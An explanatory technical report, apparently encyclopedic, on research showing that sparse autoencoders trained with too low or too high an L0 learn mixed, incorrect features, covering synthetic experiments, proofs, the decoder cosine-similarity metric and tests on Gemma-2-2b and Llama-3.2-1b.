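# "Sparse but Wrong": how a mis-set L0 gives sparse autoencoders incorrect features

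## Sparse autoencoders and the choice of L0

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a large language model to break those activations into parts that people can interpret. Ideally, each of its hidden units, or latents, responds to one concept, and only a few latents respond to any one token (a word or a piece of a word). L0 is the average number of latents that respond to a token. Anyone training an SAE has to choose an L0, and for some years researchers generally assumed that a lower L0 would lose some detail but still give an accurate picture of the activations.

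Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, dispute this. They argue that an SAE learns a language model's real features only when its L0 is about right. If L0 is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features because doing so improves its reconstruction. If L0 is too high, it learns degenerate solutions that also mix features. L0 therefore has a correct value for a given SAE and its training data, and most commonly used SAEs have an L0 below that value.

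### Features and superposition

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers called the activation vector. Trying to interpret this vector one number (one neuron) at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to a single concept monosemantic.

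The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature. The activation at a token is then the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation may be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on. A neuron is one axis of this space, and features can lie at any angle to the axes, so its value includes contributions from many features.

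Models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* exactly perpendicular directions, but many more nearly perpendicular ones. Because nearly perpendicular directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with one another. In an extreme case, three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, at strength 1, the activation has an overlap of 1 with that feature's direction and −0.5 with each of the others, so it is easy to tell which feature is active. If all three are active at strength 1, their vectors sum to zero, and the activation no longer shows that any of them is active. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

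Sparsity also makes it possible to undo superposition. Working out the strengths of many thousands of features from a much shorter vector generally has no unique answer. Bricken and colleagues explain that the problem becomes solvable only because most of those strengths are zero. The number of features active on a typical token is therefore a basic fact about the problem, and an SAE's L0 is in effect a guess at that number.

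It is not certain that L0 has a correct value. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. The argument for a correct L0 relies on the first view, because there must be a definite set of features to count.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, it first encodes an activation vector and then rebuilds it:

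a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the language model's activation vector, with *d* numbers, and a holds the activations of the SAE's *h* latents. The encoder W_enc is an *h* × *d* matrix, and each row is the direction that one latent responds to. The decoder W_dec, also called the dictionary, is a *d* × *h* matrix, and each column is the direction that one latent adds to the output. The vector b_enc shifts each latent's activation up or down. The SAE subtracts the vector b_dec from the input before encoding and adds it back after decoding, so that it works with deviations from a typical activation. The function σ sets most of the latents to zero, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a, averaged over inputs.

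A sparse autoencoder usually has far more latents than its input has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues, for example, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. If training goes well, one column of W_dec points along "country" and another along "North America", and those two latents and a few others fire at the token "Canada".

Training minimises a loss with up to three terms:

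ℒ = ‖x − x̂‖² + λₛℒₛ + λₚℒₚ

The first term is the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, and its average over the data is the mean squared error (MSE). The term ℒₛ, weighted by the coefficient λₛ, penalises the SAE for using many latents. Some types of SAE omit this term. The last term, weighted by λₚ, addresses latents that stop firing altogether during training. In one common version, these dead latents are trained to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, which helps bring them back into use.

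Researchers train sparse autoencoders to reconstruct their input accurately from few latents, and hope that those latents will be interpretable. The loss has no term that rewards a latent for matching a single concept.

### How different SAEs set L0

Early SAEs, including that of Bricken and colleagues, used a ReLU for σ, which sets negative values to zero, and a penalty on L1, the sum of all latent activations. L1 is easy to train on but is an imperfect proxy for L0, because it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence. This shrinks all the SAE's activations and makes its reconstruction less accurate. Three later designs avoid this problem but differ in how directly they control L0.

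The simplest method is TopK. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept the *k* largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero. They needed no sparsity penalty, since L0 is *k*. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK to study reasoning models while avoiding the shrinkage that L1 causes.

TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, however much information the token carries. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) applied the limit to the whole batch instead. For a batch of *n* tokens, BatchTopK keeps the *n* × *k* largest activations wherever they occur. For example, if a batch has three tokens, the SAE has five latents, and *k* is 2, BatchTopK keeps the six largest of the fifteen activations.

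| Token | Latent activations, largest first | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "Canada" | 3.1, 2.4, 1.9, 1.2, 0.4 | 3.1, 2.4 | 3.1, 2.4, 1.9, 1.2 |
| "runs" | 2.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.0, 0.7 | 2.0 |

Both methods have an L0 of 2. TopK drops two strong activations on "Canada" and keeps a weak one on "the", while BatchTopK keeps four on "Canada" and one on each of the other tokens. With *k* at 1, BatchTopK would keep only three activations: two on "Canada", one on "runs" and none on "the".

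In real SAEs, the number of active latents varies much more between inputs. Bussmann and colleagues saw their SAE use a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Because the limit applies to a whole batch, L0 doesn't have to be a whole number. For example, a batch of 500 inputs at an L0 of 1.8 keeps 900 activations. This fine control is one reason Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose BatchTopK for most of their experiments. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces the batch rule, so which latents fire on a token no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

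JumpReLU SAEs use thresholds from the start. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gave each latent its own threshold θ, which is adjusted during training. Activations above θ pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents. That number changes in jumps, so it gives no usable gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimated how the *average* loss would change if a threshold moved slightly. Under their formula, a threshold stops moving when the activations right at its edge reduce the squared error by exactly λ on average, so λ is in effect the reduction in error needed to justify one more active latent.

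Researchers can't predict exactly what L0 a given sparsity coefficient will produce. To get SAEs with about 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 respectively on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. In practice, researchers train SAEs at several coefficients and keep those that land near the L0 they wanted. The version of JumpReLU in *Sparse but Wrong*, which follows a recipe from Anthropic, replaces the strict count of active latents with a smooth function that is close to 0 for an inactive latent and close to 1 for a strongly active one, but the coefficient plays the same role. Researchers therefore choose L0 in all three types of SAE, directly in TopK and BatchTopK and indirectly in JumpReLU.

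### The sparsity–reconstruction plot

For a dictionary of fixed size, allowing more latents to fire normally gives a better reconstruction. Researchers who introduce a new type of SAE therefore usually train a series of SAEs at different L0 values and plot reconstruction error against L0, with one curve for each type. The type with the lowest curve is judged the best. Gao and colleagues used such a plot to show that TopK beat ReLU at 32,768 latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used such plots to support JumpReLU, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, and Bussmann and colleagues did the same for BatchTopK.

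Reading the plots like this assumes that, at a given L0, the SAE with the better reconstruction is the better SAE. That seems reasonable, since training optimises reconstruction and a lower error is normally a good sign in machine learning. It also assumes that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other. Most practitioners would expect a very high L0 to spoil an SAE, because a code in which hundreds or thousands of latents fire on every token is hardly sparse. Below that point, they treated L0 as a matter of preference. They expected a smaller value to make fewer latents fire and the reconstruction somewhat less accurate, but to leave the directions in the dictionary unchanged.

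Gao and colleagues, who drew some of these plots, cautioned that a better curve does not always mean more useful features. They gave the example of an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1, which could reconstruct every input perfectly because one of its latents would always match, but we would learn nothing from its latents. They also tested their GPT-2 Small SAEs on 61 classification tasks, looking for the single latent that best predicted each label, and found that scores rose and then fell as *k* increased. This suggests that an intermediate *k* is best, but other measures gave different results. For instance, simple explanations based on token patterns got worse as L0 increased. Gao and colleagues called the effect of L0 "more complicated" than that of dictionary size.

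The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* also calls these plots insufficient for judging how well SAEs extract concepts, because no SAE is guaranteed to uncover every concept. Its objection is about how well an SAE's design matches the structure of the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise a more serious problem for the plots, because they find that at low L0 a dictionary of the true features scores worse than an incorrect one. Researchers still commonly compare SAEs at equal L0. For example, *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, which adds a small dense component to BatchTopK and other SAEs, reports gains "at matched sparsity", though it measures them with probing tasks and not reconstruction alone.

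### Why the question came up in 2025

By 2025 researchers were testing SAEs on practical tasks, often with disappointing results. In a post of 26 March 2025, listed on LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on downstream tasks and said it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that SAEs with low L0 did worse in two papers from that year, one by Kantamneni and colleagues on sparse probing (detecting a labelled concept from a handful of latents) and one by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues on a nested design called Matryoshka SAEs. They suspected that the latents in these SAEs were wrong, and that the problem was not just a loss of detail in the reconstruction.

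Their answer first appeared on LessWrong on 19 July 2025, in the post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*. It described experiments on a small synthetic dataset and proposed that researchers assume a correct L0 exists and try to find it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) submitted the first preprint of *Sparse but Wrong* on 22 August. A companion post, "The 'Sparsity vs Reconstruction Tradeoff' Illusion", followed on 26 August and covered only the sparsity-reconstruction plots.

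*Sparse but Wrong* later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, with substantive changes from the preprint. The 2025 preprint's abstract covered only BatchTopK SAEs and offered "a method to determine the correct L0 value". The ICML version also covers JumpReLU SAEs, adds mathematical proofs, and uses a different main metric. It makes a weaker claim for this metric, describing it as a proxy that can help guide the search for the correct L0.

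## How the wrong L0 mixes features

We can't check directly whether an SAE has found a language model's true features, because we don't know what they are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore began with synthetic data. They chose a set of perpendicular directions as the features and gave each one a probability of firing and a typical strength. Each training input is the sum of the features that fire. The true L0 is the average number of features that fire on an input, and a correct SAE has one latent pointing along each feature.

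### Five features

The smallest dataset has five features, f0 to f4, in a 20-dimensional space. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature f0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8. They started it at the correct solution, so any change would have to come from the training loss. Training moved it away from that solution. The latents for f1 to f4 each gained a positive component of f0, but none of each other's features. When the correlation was −0.4, the same latents gained a negative component of f0 instead. When it was zero, there was no mixing.

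The mixing increased as the correlation grew stronger and as L0 fell further below 2. When L0 was below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features. When the features overlapped slightly, as they do in a real model, the pattern was the same but noisier.

The negative components may matter most for language models, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry latent with a negative "Harry Potter" component, which would make no sense to anyone trying to interpret the latent. An SAE with a low L0 could have many such components in every latent.

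### Fifty features

The larger dataset has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with a random mix of positive and negative correlations. The first feature fires most often (on roughly a third of inputs) and the last fires least often (on about 5%). The true L0 is 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

| SAE's L0 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 (too low) | Every latent mixes features, and the latents for frequent features are the worst |
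| 11 (correct) | Every latent matches one true feature |
| 18 (too high) | Some latents mix features, but many are still correct |

An earlier experiment in *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* found a similar difference. It used 20 features with a true L0 of about 5, and f0 was positively correlated with all the others. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed f0 into every other latent. At 6, a few latents were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly wrong, but neither SAE mixed in f0 systematically. Latents for rare features are damaged more when L0 is too high, and those for frequent features are damaged more when it is too low.

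### Why the wrong SAE reconstructs better

At low L0, the reconstruction loss causes the mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a ground-truth SAE for the 50-feature data by setting its latents equal to the true features. They limited it to an L0 of 5 and compared its error on 100,000 inputs with that of the SAE they had trained at the same L0. The ground-truth SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE had 2.73.

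The features that the ground-truth SAE leaves out roughly account for the 4.88. An average input has 11 active features, but this SAE can use only five latents, so it leaves out the six weakest features. Their squared strengths average about 0.8 and total about 4.8. A latent that mixes several correlated features can partly rebuild each of them, so it recovers some of what the ground-truth SAE misses.

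The comparison is a little unfair to the ground-truth SAE, which has no biases, while the other SAE has biases that training can adjust. However, by a similar rough calculation, even the best decoder bias would reduce the ground-truth SAE's error only to about 4, which is still well above 2.73.

Sparsity–reconstruction plots can therefore rank an incorrect SAE above a correct one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew such a plot for the 50-feature data, the trained SAEs reconstructed the data better than the ground-truth SAE when L0 was below 11. This was true even of the SAE trained at an L0 of 1. The companion post, *The "Sparsity vs Reconstruction Tradeoff" Illusion*, calls that SAE a "monstrosity" because its latents have almost no relation to the true features. If someone invented a training method that always found the true features, researchers who compared it with other methods at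 a low L0 would reject it.

Later work suggests that good reconstruction is weak evidence of correct features, even when L0 is correct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8). These features overlap far more than those in the 50-feature data, which makes the task much harder, but the result shows that the correct L0 doesn't guarantee correct features.

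*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar disagreement in a larger dataset with 16,384 features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. The type of SAE that reconstructed inputs best was poor at recovering features, and the type that recovered features best had poor reconstruction. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction but made the latents slightly worse at detecting features, as we would expect if SAEs use correlations to reduce their error.

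### A proof for two features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that low L0 rewards mixing features. They start with the simplest case, which has two perpendicular features, f1 and f2, and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can fire on each input. The SAE has no biases, and its encoder and decoder use the same directions. The latent that overlaps more with the input fires, and the reconstruction is the input's projection onto that latent.

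The proof keeps the second latent at f2 and varies the first:

l1 = (αf1 + (1 − α)f2) / √(α² + (1 − α)²)

At α = 1, the first latent is exactly f1, so the SAE is correct. Smaller values of α mix in some of f2. In the paper's worked example, f1 fires alone on 40% of inputs, both features fire on 40%, and neither fires on the remaining 20%. Each feature has strength 1 when it fires. The table gives the squared error for the correct SAE, for a mixed SAE with α = 0.6, and for a third SAE that the proof doesn't cover.

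| Input | Probability | Correct: f1 and f2 | Mixed: α = 0.6 | Composite: f1 and (f1 + f2)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f1 alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0.308 | 0 |
| f1 and f2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.077 | 0 |
| Expected loss | | 0.4 | 0.154 | 0 |

The correct SAE reconstructs the input perfectly when f1 fires alone, but when both features fire it can reconstruct only one of them. The mixed SAE makes a small error in both cases, and its expected loss is less than half the correct SAE's.

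In this example, however, the best SAE has a clean latent for f1 and a composite latent for f1 and f2 together, rather than the mixed latents that the proof describes. Because f2 never fires alone, a separate latent for it is of little use, and replacing that latent with the composite one lets the SAE reconstruct every input perfectly. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the same general problem, in which a composite latent can match the reconstruction of separate latents at a lower L0.

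The example still supports the main claim, since the correct SAE does worse than one that combines features. But it doesn't represent the larger experiments well. Mixing in those experiments was spread across many latents, possibly because five features can fire in 32 combinations, which is too many for five latents to cover.

### The general theorem

A second theorem, also for a TopK SAE without biases, covers any number of features and any K. It shows that when K is too low, the correct SAE isn't even a local minimum of the loss. Some very small change to its latents will reduce the error, so training will move away from it.

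Suppose that features i and j are both active on an input, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, and that latent i fires but latent j doesn't make the top K. The SAE then misses feature j entirely, which adds mⱼ² to the error. Now tilt latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε. The error from these two features becomes

(mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²)

For small ε, this is a reduction of about 2εmᵢmⱼ. The tilt increases the error on inputs where feature j is absent, or where both latents fire, but only in proportion to ε². So when ε is small enough, the reduction is larger than the increase.

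For example, suppose both strengths are 1 and ε is 0.1. On an input where the SAE misses feature j, the tilt reduces the error from 1 to about 0.80. On an input where latent i fires and feature j is absent, it raises the error from 0 to about 0.01. The tilt therefore reduces the total error even if the second kind of input is 15 times as common as the first.

Averaged over all inputs, the slope of the loss at the correct solution is

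−2 P(A) E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

where A is the event that latent i fires while feature j is active but latent j is left out. If A ever happens, the slope is negative and tilting latent i towards feature j helps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that when K is too low this applies to nearly every pair of features, which fits their finding that every latent was affected.

### The missing decoder bias

Checking the theorem against the experiments reveals two problems that *Sparse but Wrong* doesn't discuss. The arguments about them in this section and the next are this report's own analysis.

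The first problem is the sign of the mixing. Active features have positive strengths, so mᵢmⱼ is always positive and the slope is always negative. The theorem therefore predicts positive mixing for every pair of features that sometimes fire together, whatever their correlation. But in the five-feature experiment, negative correlation produced negative mixing and zero correlation produced none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that correlation determines the sign of E[mᵢmⱼ | A], but this expectation is an average of positive numbers, so it is always positive.

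The likely explanation is the decoder bias, which the SAEs in the experiments have and the proof leaves out. The bias adds the same vector to every reconstruction, so it can supply an average amount of any feature that the SAE often misses. If bᵢ and bⱼ are the amounts of features i and j in the bias, the slope becomes

−2 P(B) E[(mᵢ − bᵢ)(mⱼ − bⱼ) | B]

where B is the event that latent i fires and latent j doesn't, whether or not feature j is active (mⱼ is zero if it isn't). The best value of bⱼ is roughly the average of mⱼ over all inputs on which latent j is silent. The sign of the mixing then depends on whether the missing feature is above or below that average when latent i fires.

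To see this with the numbers from the five-feature experiment, imagine that the latent for f0 never fires. Feature f0 is active on 40% of inputs, so if its strength is 1, the best bias contains 0.4 of it. When f1 fires, what remains to be explained depends on the correlation:

| Correlation of f0 with f1 | How often f0 is active when f1 fires | Average left after the bias | Predicted mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
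| 0.4 | 64% | +0.24 | Positive |
| 0 | 40% | 0 | None |
| −0.4 | 16% | −0.24 | Negative |

The predicted signs match the experiment in all three cases.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) provides direct evidence that the bias behaves this way. It studies SAEs with too few latents, which also mix correlated features. When an SAE with one latent was trained on two independent features that fired on 25% and 20% of inputs, the latent learned the first feature cleanly, and the decoder bias learned the second at a strength of 0.2, exactly its average. When the features were correlated, the latent gained a component of the second feature with the same sign as the correlation. A strong enough sparsity penalty could prevent the positive mixing.

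So the claim that features only need to fire together to be mixed, even if they are uncorrelated, holds for the SAE in the proof but not for those in the experiments. This may matter little in practice, because Chanin and colleagues expect nearly every feature in a language model to have some correlation with others.

### TopK and BatchTopK

The second problem is the definition of a K that is too low. The theorem applies whenever *any* input has more than K active features, which can happen even when K equals or exceeds the true L0. The two-feature proof conflates these conditions by assuming that the average number of active features exceeds 1 whenever the two features sometimes fire together. Suppose that f1 alone, f2 alone and both together each occur on 10% of inputs. The average is then only 0.4, but a TopK SAE with K = 1 will still miss a feature on one input in ten.

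This is the normal situation for plain TopK. If the five features in the small dataset fired independently, about 32% of inputs would have three or more active, even though the average is 2. A TopK SAE with K = 2 would miss at least one feature on each of these inputs, and would have more latents available than it needs on inputs with fewer than two active features. There may be no K at which the correct dictionary is the best one.

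BatchTopK largely avoids this problem because its limit applies to the whole batch. A batch of 500 inputs from the same data would have about 1,000 active features, typically give or take 25. An L0 of 2 allows exactly 1,000 activations, so the SAE would rarely have to leave out more than a few percent of the active features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK, but they expect their BatchTopK results to apply to it because the designs are similar. That seems reasonable for the damage at low L0, but it is less convincing for the finding that an SAE learns the true features when its L0 matches the true L0. That finding may rely on BatchTopK letting the number of active latents vary between inputs.

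It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with equally common features, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered almost none. About 44% of their inputs would have had more than 20 active features, so the theorem's condition held. But their features were independent, so with a decoder bias there should be little reason to mix them. A latent could also contain a fair amount of another feature and still pass their 0.8 threshold. A better test would compare TopK and BatchTopK on correlated features at the true L0.

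### Why too high an L0 fails differently

When L0 is too high, the correct SAE can still reconstruct every input in the 50-feature data perfectly, using 11 latents on average and leaving the rest of its allowance unused. But many other dictionaries can also reconstruct every input perfectly, so the loss is the same for all of them. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* gives this explanation for its own results.

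A small example shows how this works. Suppose that there are two perpendicular features and only one is ever active at a time. Consider an SAE with these latents, leaving aside their lengths:

l1 = f1 − ½f2

l2 = f2 − ½f1

Both latents are mixtures, but l1 + ½l2 = ¾f1, so the SAE can rebuild f1 exactly by firing both in the right proportions, and it can rebuild f2 in the same way. If it can use two latents per input, its error is zero, the same as for the correct SAE. The error would still be zero if we replaced ½ with any number between 0 and 1. If the SAE can use only one latent per input, only the correct dictionary has zero error, so a tight enough limit on L0 picks out the true features.

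This explains why the damage at high L0 has no consistent pattern. Training can stop at any of the dictionaries that reconstruct perfectly, and some of the SAE's latents may be correct by then. This also helps explain why, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, an SAE can recover if its L0 starts too high and comes down during training, but can't fully recover if its L0 starts too low.

Another experiment in the LessWrong post supports this account. On the 20-feature data, where the true L0 is about 5, the post combined two reconstruction losses, one with an L0 of 4 and one with an L0 of 8, neither of which works alone. With equal weights, the SAE still mixed features, but when the L0 of 8 had 20 times the weight, it learned all the true features. The small low-L0 term seems to have been strong enough to select the correct dictionary from the many that reconstruct well at an L0 of 8, but too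 weak to cause mixing itself.

In a real language model, features overlap and an SAE never reconstructs its input perfectly, so different dictionaries are unlikely to have exactly the same loss. Extra latents might reduce the error by fitting the overlaps between features. *SynthSAEBench* found something like this in matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time. As the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. If ordinary SAEs do the same when their L0 is too high, wrong features would give them a lower loss than the correct ones.

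## Choosing L0, and the tests on Gemma and Llama

To choose L0 for a language model, researchers need a way to detect mixing without knowing the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the angles between the SAE's decoder directions. Reconstruction error doesn't work for this purpose because mixing can lower it.

### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity, or c_dec, is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents:

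c_dec = [2 / (h(h − 1))] × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j

Here *h* is the number of latents and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs.

To see why mixing raises c_dec, suppose that each latent should track its own feature fᵢ but also contains an amount γᵢ of a shared feature g:

dᵢ = √(1 − γᵢ²) fᵢ + γᵢ g

If the features are perpendicular, the cosine between latents i and j is γᵢγⱼ. For example, if three latents contain 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 of g, their pairwise cosines are 0.06, −0.12 and −0.08, and c_dec is about 0.087. If the latents contained no g, c_dec would be 0. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative cosines from cancelling.

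Theorem G.1 in *Sparse but Wrong* generalises this calculation, showing that c_dec is higher for a dictionary in which at least two latents contain some of g than for the clean dictionary. L0 doesn't appear in the theorem, so the theorem doesn't prove that c_dec is lowest at the true L0. A dictionary with a low c_dec can also still be incorrect. For example, the directions (f1 + f2)/√2 and (f1 − f2)/√2 are perpendicular, so their c_dec is 0, but each is an equal mixture of two features.

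Real features also overlap, so even a correct dictionary would have a c_dec above 0. In Gemma-2-2b, whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the effect of mixing to outweigh this background, but whether it does depends on how much mixing there is. By a rough calculation, if every latent contained 0.1 of the same feature, c_dec would rise only from about 0.017 to 0.0185, so the metric detects heavy mixing better than slight mixing.

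The evidence that c_dec is lowest at the true L0 is experimental. On the 50-feature data, it was lowest at about the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The minimum stayed in roughly the same place when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions so that they overlapped. They also trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the original data. For these, c_dec was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The correct L0 therefore depends on the width of the SAE as well as on the data, and is generally lower for narrower SAEs.

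The 2025 preprint used a different main metric, the *n*th decoder projection. It is calculated by projecting a batch of inputs onto every decoder direction, sorting all the projections from largest to smallest, and taking the one at position *n* times the batch size. With 500 inputs from the 50-feature data and *n* = 12, this is the 6,000th largest of 25,000 projections. Only about 5,500 of them involve a feature that is present in the input, so in a correct SAE the 6,000th should be close to zero. Mixed latents make the 6,000th projection larger because they also project onto many inputs that lack their main feature. This metric was also lowest at an L0 of 11 for both *n* = 12 and *n* = 18, although the shape of the curve depended on *n*.

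The preprint offered c_dec as an alternative and recommended trying both. The ICML version made c_dec the main metric. c_dec is simpler to use because it needs only the decoder weights and doesn't require choosing *n*.

### Results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. They trained three SAEs at each L0 with different random seeds, using 500 million tokens of text for each SAE. They then compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, using 1 billion tokens.

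"Sparse but Wrong" checks c_dec against sparse probing results on a benchmark of over 100 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. A typical task is to detect whether a text is in French. Sparse probing selects the *k* latents most informative about the label and trains a simple classifier on them alone. If an SAE latent tracks the concept well, the classifier should do well even when *k* is small.

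| Model and layer | SAE type | How c_dec varies with L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1b, layer 7 | BatchTopK | Clear minimum, with an elbow near 200 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 5 | BatchTopK | Steep at low L0, an elbow near 200, then a long flat stretch that contains the minimum |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Minimum near 200 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Minimum at about 250–300 |

The elbow is the point just above the L0 values at which c_dec rises sharply. In all four cases, probing performance peaked at about the elbow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also plotted c_dec and probing scores for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b, but didn't name a best L0 for that layer.

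On synthetic data, the rule was to choose the L0 with the lowest c_dec. That rule doesn't work well for layer 5 of Gemma, where the curve is so flat that its lowest point is a poor guide to the right L0. The curve's elbow fits the probing results better, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso seem to have chosen it after seeing the same curves they use to support it. They also give no formula for locating the elbow, so two people could read somewhat different values from the same plot.

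BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs both had a high c_dec and poor probing scores at low L0. At high L0, c_dec rose much less for JumpReLU SAEs than for BatchTopK SAEs, and the JumpReLU SAEs were much better at probing.

A possible reason is that latents need different thresholds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected inputs onto the decoders of BatchTopK SAEs from layer 12 and plotted histograms of the projections. With little mixing, most projections should lie in a narrow peak around zero. The peak was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but the histogram also had a hump above about 10.

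"Sparse but Wrong" suggests that an L0 of 750 may be too high for some latents and too low for others. A BatchTopK SAE can't adjust for this because it uses one threshold for all latents, whereas a JumpReLU SAE has a separate threshold for each. Consistent with this explanation, JumpReLU thresholds varied more between latents as L0 increased. The histogram alone is weaker evidence, because latents that are firing should have large projections even if the explanation is wrong, and at an L0 of 750 about 2% of the latents fire on each token. If the explanation is right, even the best L0 for a BatchTopK SAE is a compromise between latents.

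### How reliable is the probing check?

Probing is the only outside evidence that an L0 near 200 is right for these models, so its noise level matters. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six common tests of SAE quality. The most reliable was a version of the Kantamneni benchmark with 113 tasks.

Chanin first ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. With *k* = 5, the 113-task benchmark gave an average accuracy of 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002. By his calculation, a gap of less than 0.008 between two SAEs, each tested once, could easily be noise. In the layer 12 experiment, F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) ranged from roughly 0.78 to 0.84 across L0 values. He measured the noise for accuracy, not F1, but a range that wide is unlikely to be noise in the test.

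Retraining the SAE adds more noise. Chanin trained four similar variants of one SAE design, with three seeds for each variant. With *k* = 16, a different variant scored highest on the benchmark for each seed. The tests on layers 12 and 20 also used *k* = 16. An SAE with an L0 of 10 differs from one with an L0 of 200 far more than these variants differed from one another, so the finding that very low L0 hurts probing probably holds. But we are unlikely to learn from probing whether an L0 of 200 is better than 250.

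Probing may also favour an L0 that is too high. The classifier can set its own threshold for each latent, so probing doesn't penalise a latent for firing too often. Chanin compared probing scores with the ground truth in synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench*, using 35 trained SAEs and a few controls. The scores tracked how well the latents' directions matched the true features more closely than they tracked how accurately the latents fired. Directions still matched well at high L0, while for most types of SAE the latents fired less accurately beyond a clear optimum. The L0 with the best probing score could therefore be above the L0 at which latents fire most accurately.

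Probing and c_dec both point to an L0 of about 200. Their agreement is better evidence than either result would be alone, because c_dec uses only the decoder and probing uses only the encoder. Probing doesn't depend on the decoder, so a Gemma SAE's score on the 113-task benchmark stayed at 0.881 when Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among its latents.

The evidence is narrow because it comes from three layers of one model with about 2 billion parameters and one layer of another with about 1 billion. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that training SAEs at many L0 values for every layer would have cost too much, and they have no reason to expect other layers to behave differently. It is an open question whether the results hold for larger models.

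"Sparse but Wrong" recommends treating c_dec as "one signal among several" and using it alongside tests such as sparse probing where those exist. It describes c_dec as more reliable for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low, than for finding the exact optimum. It suggests that c_dec will be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

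### Ways to set L0

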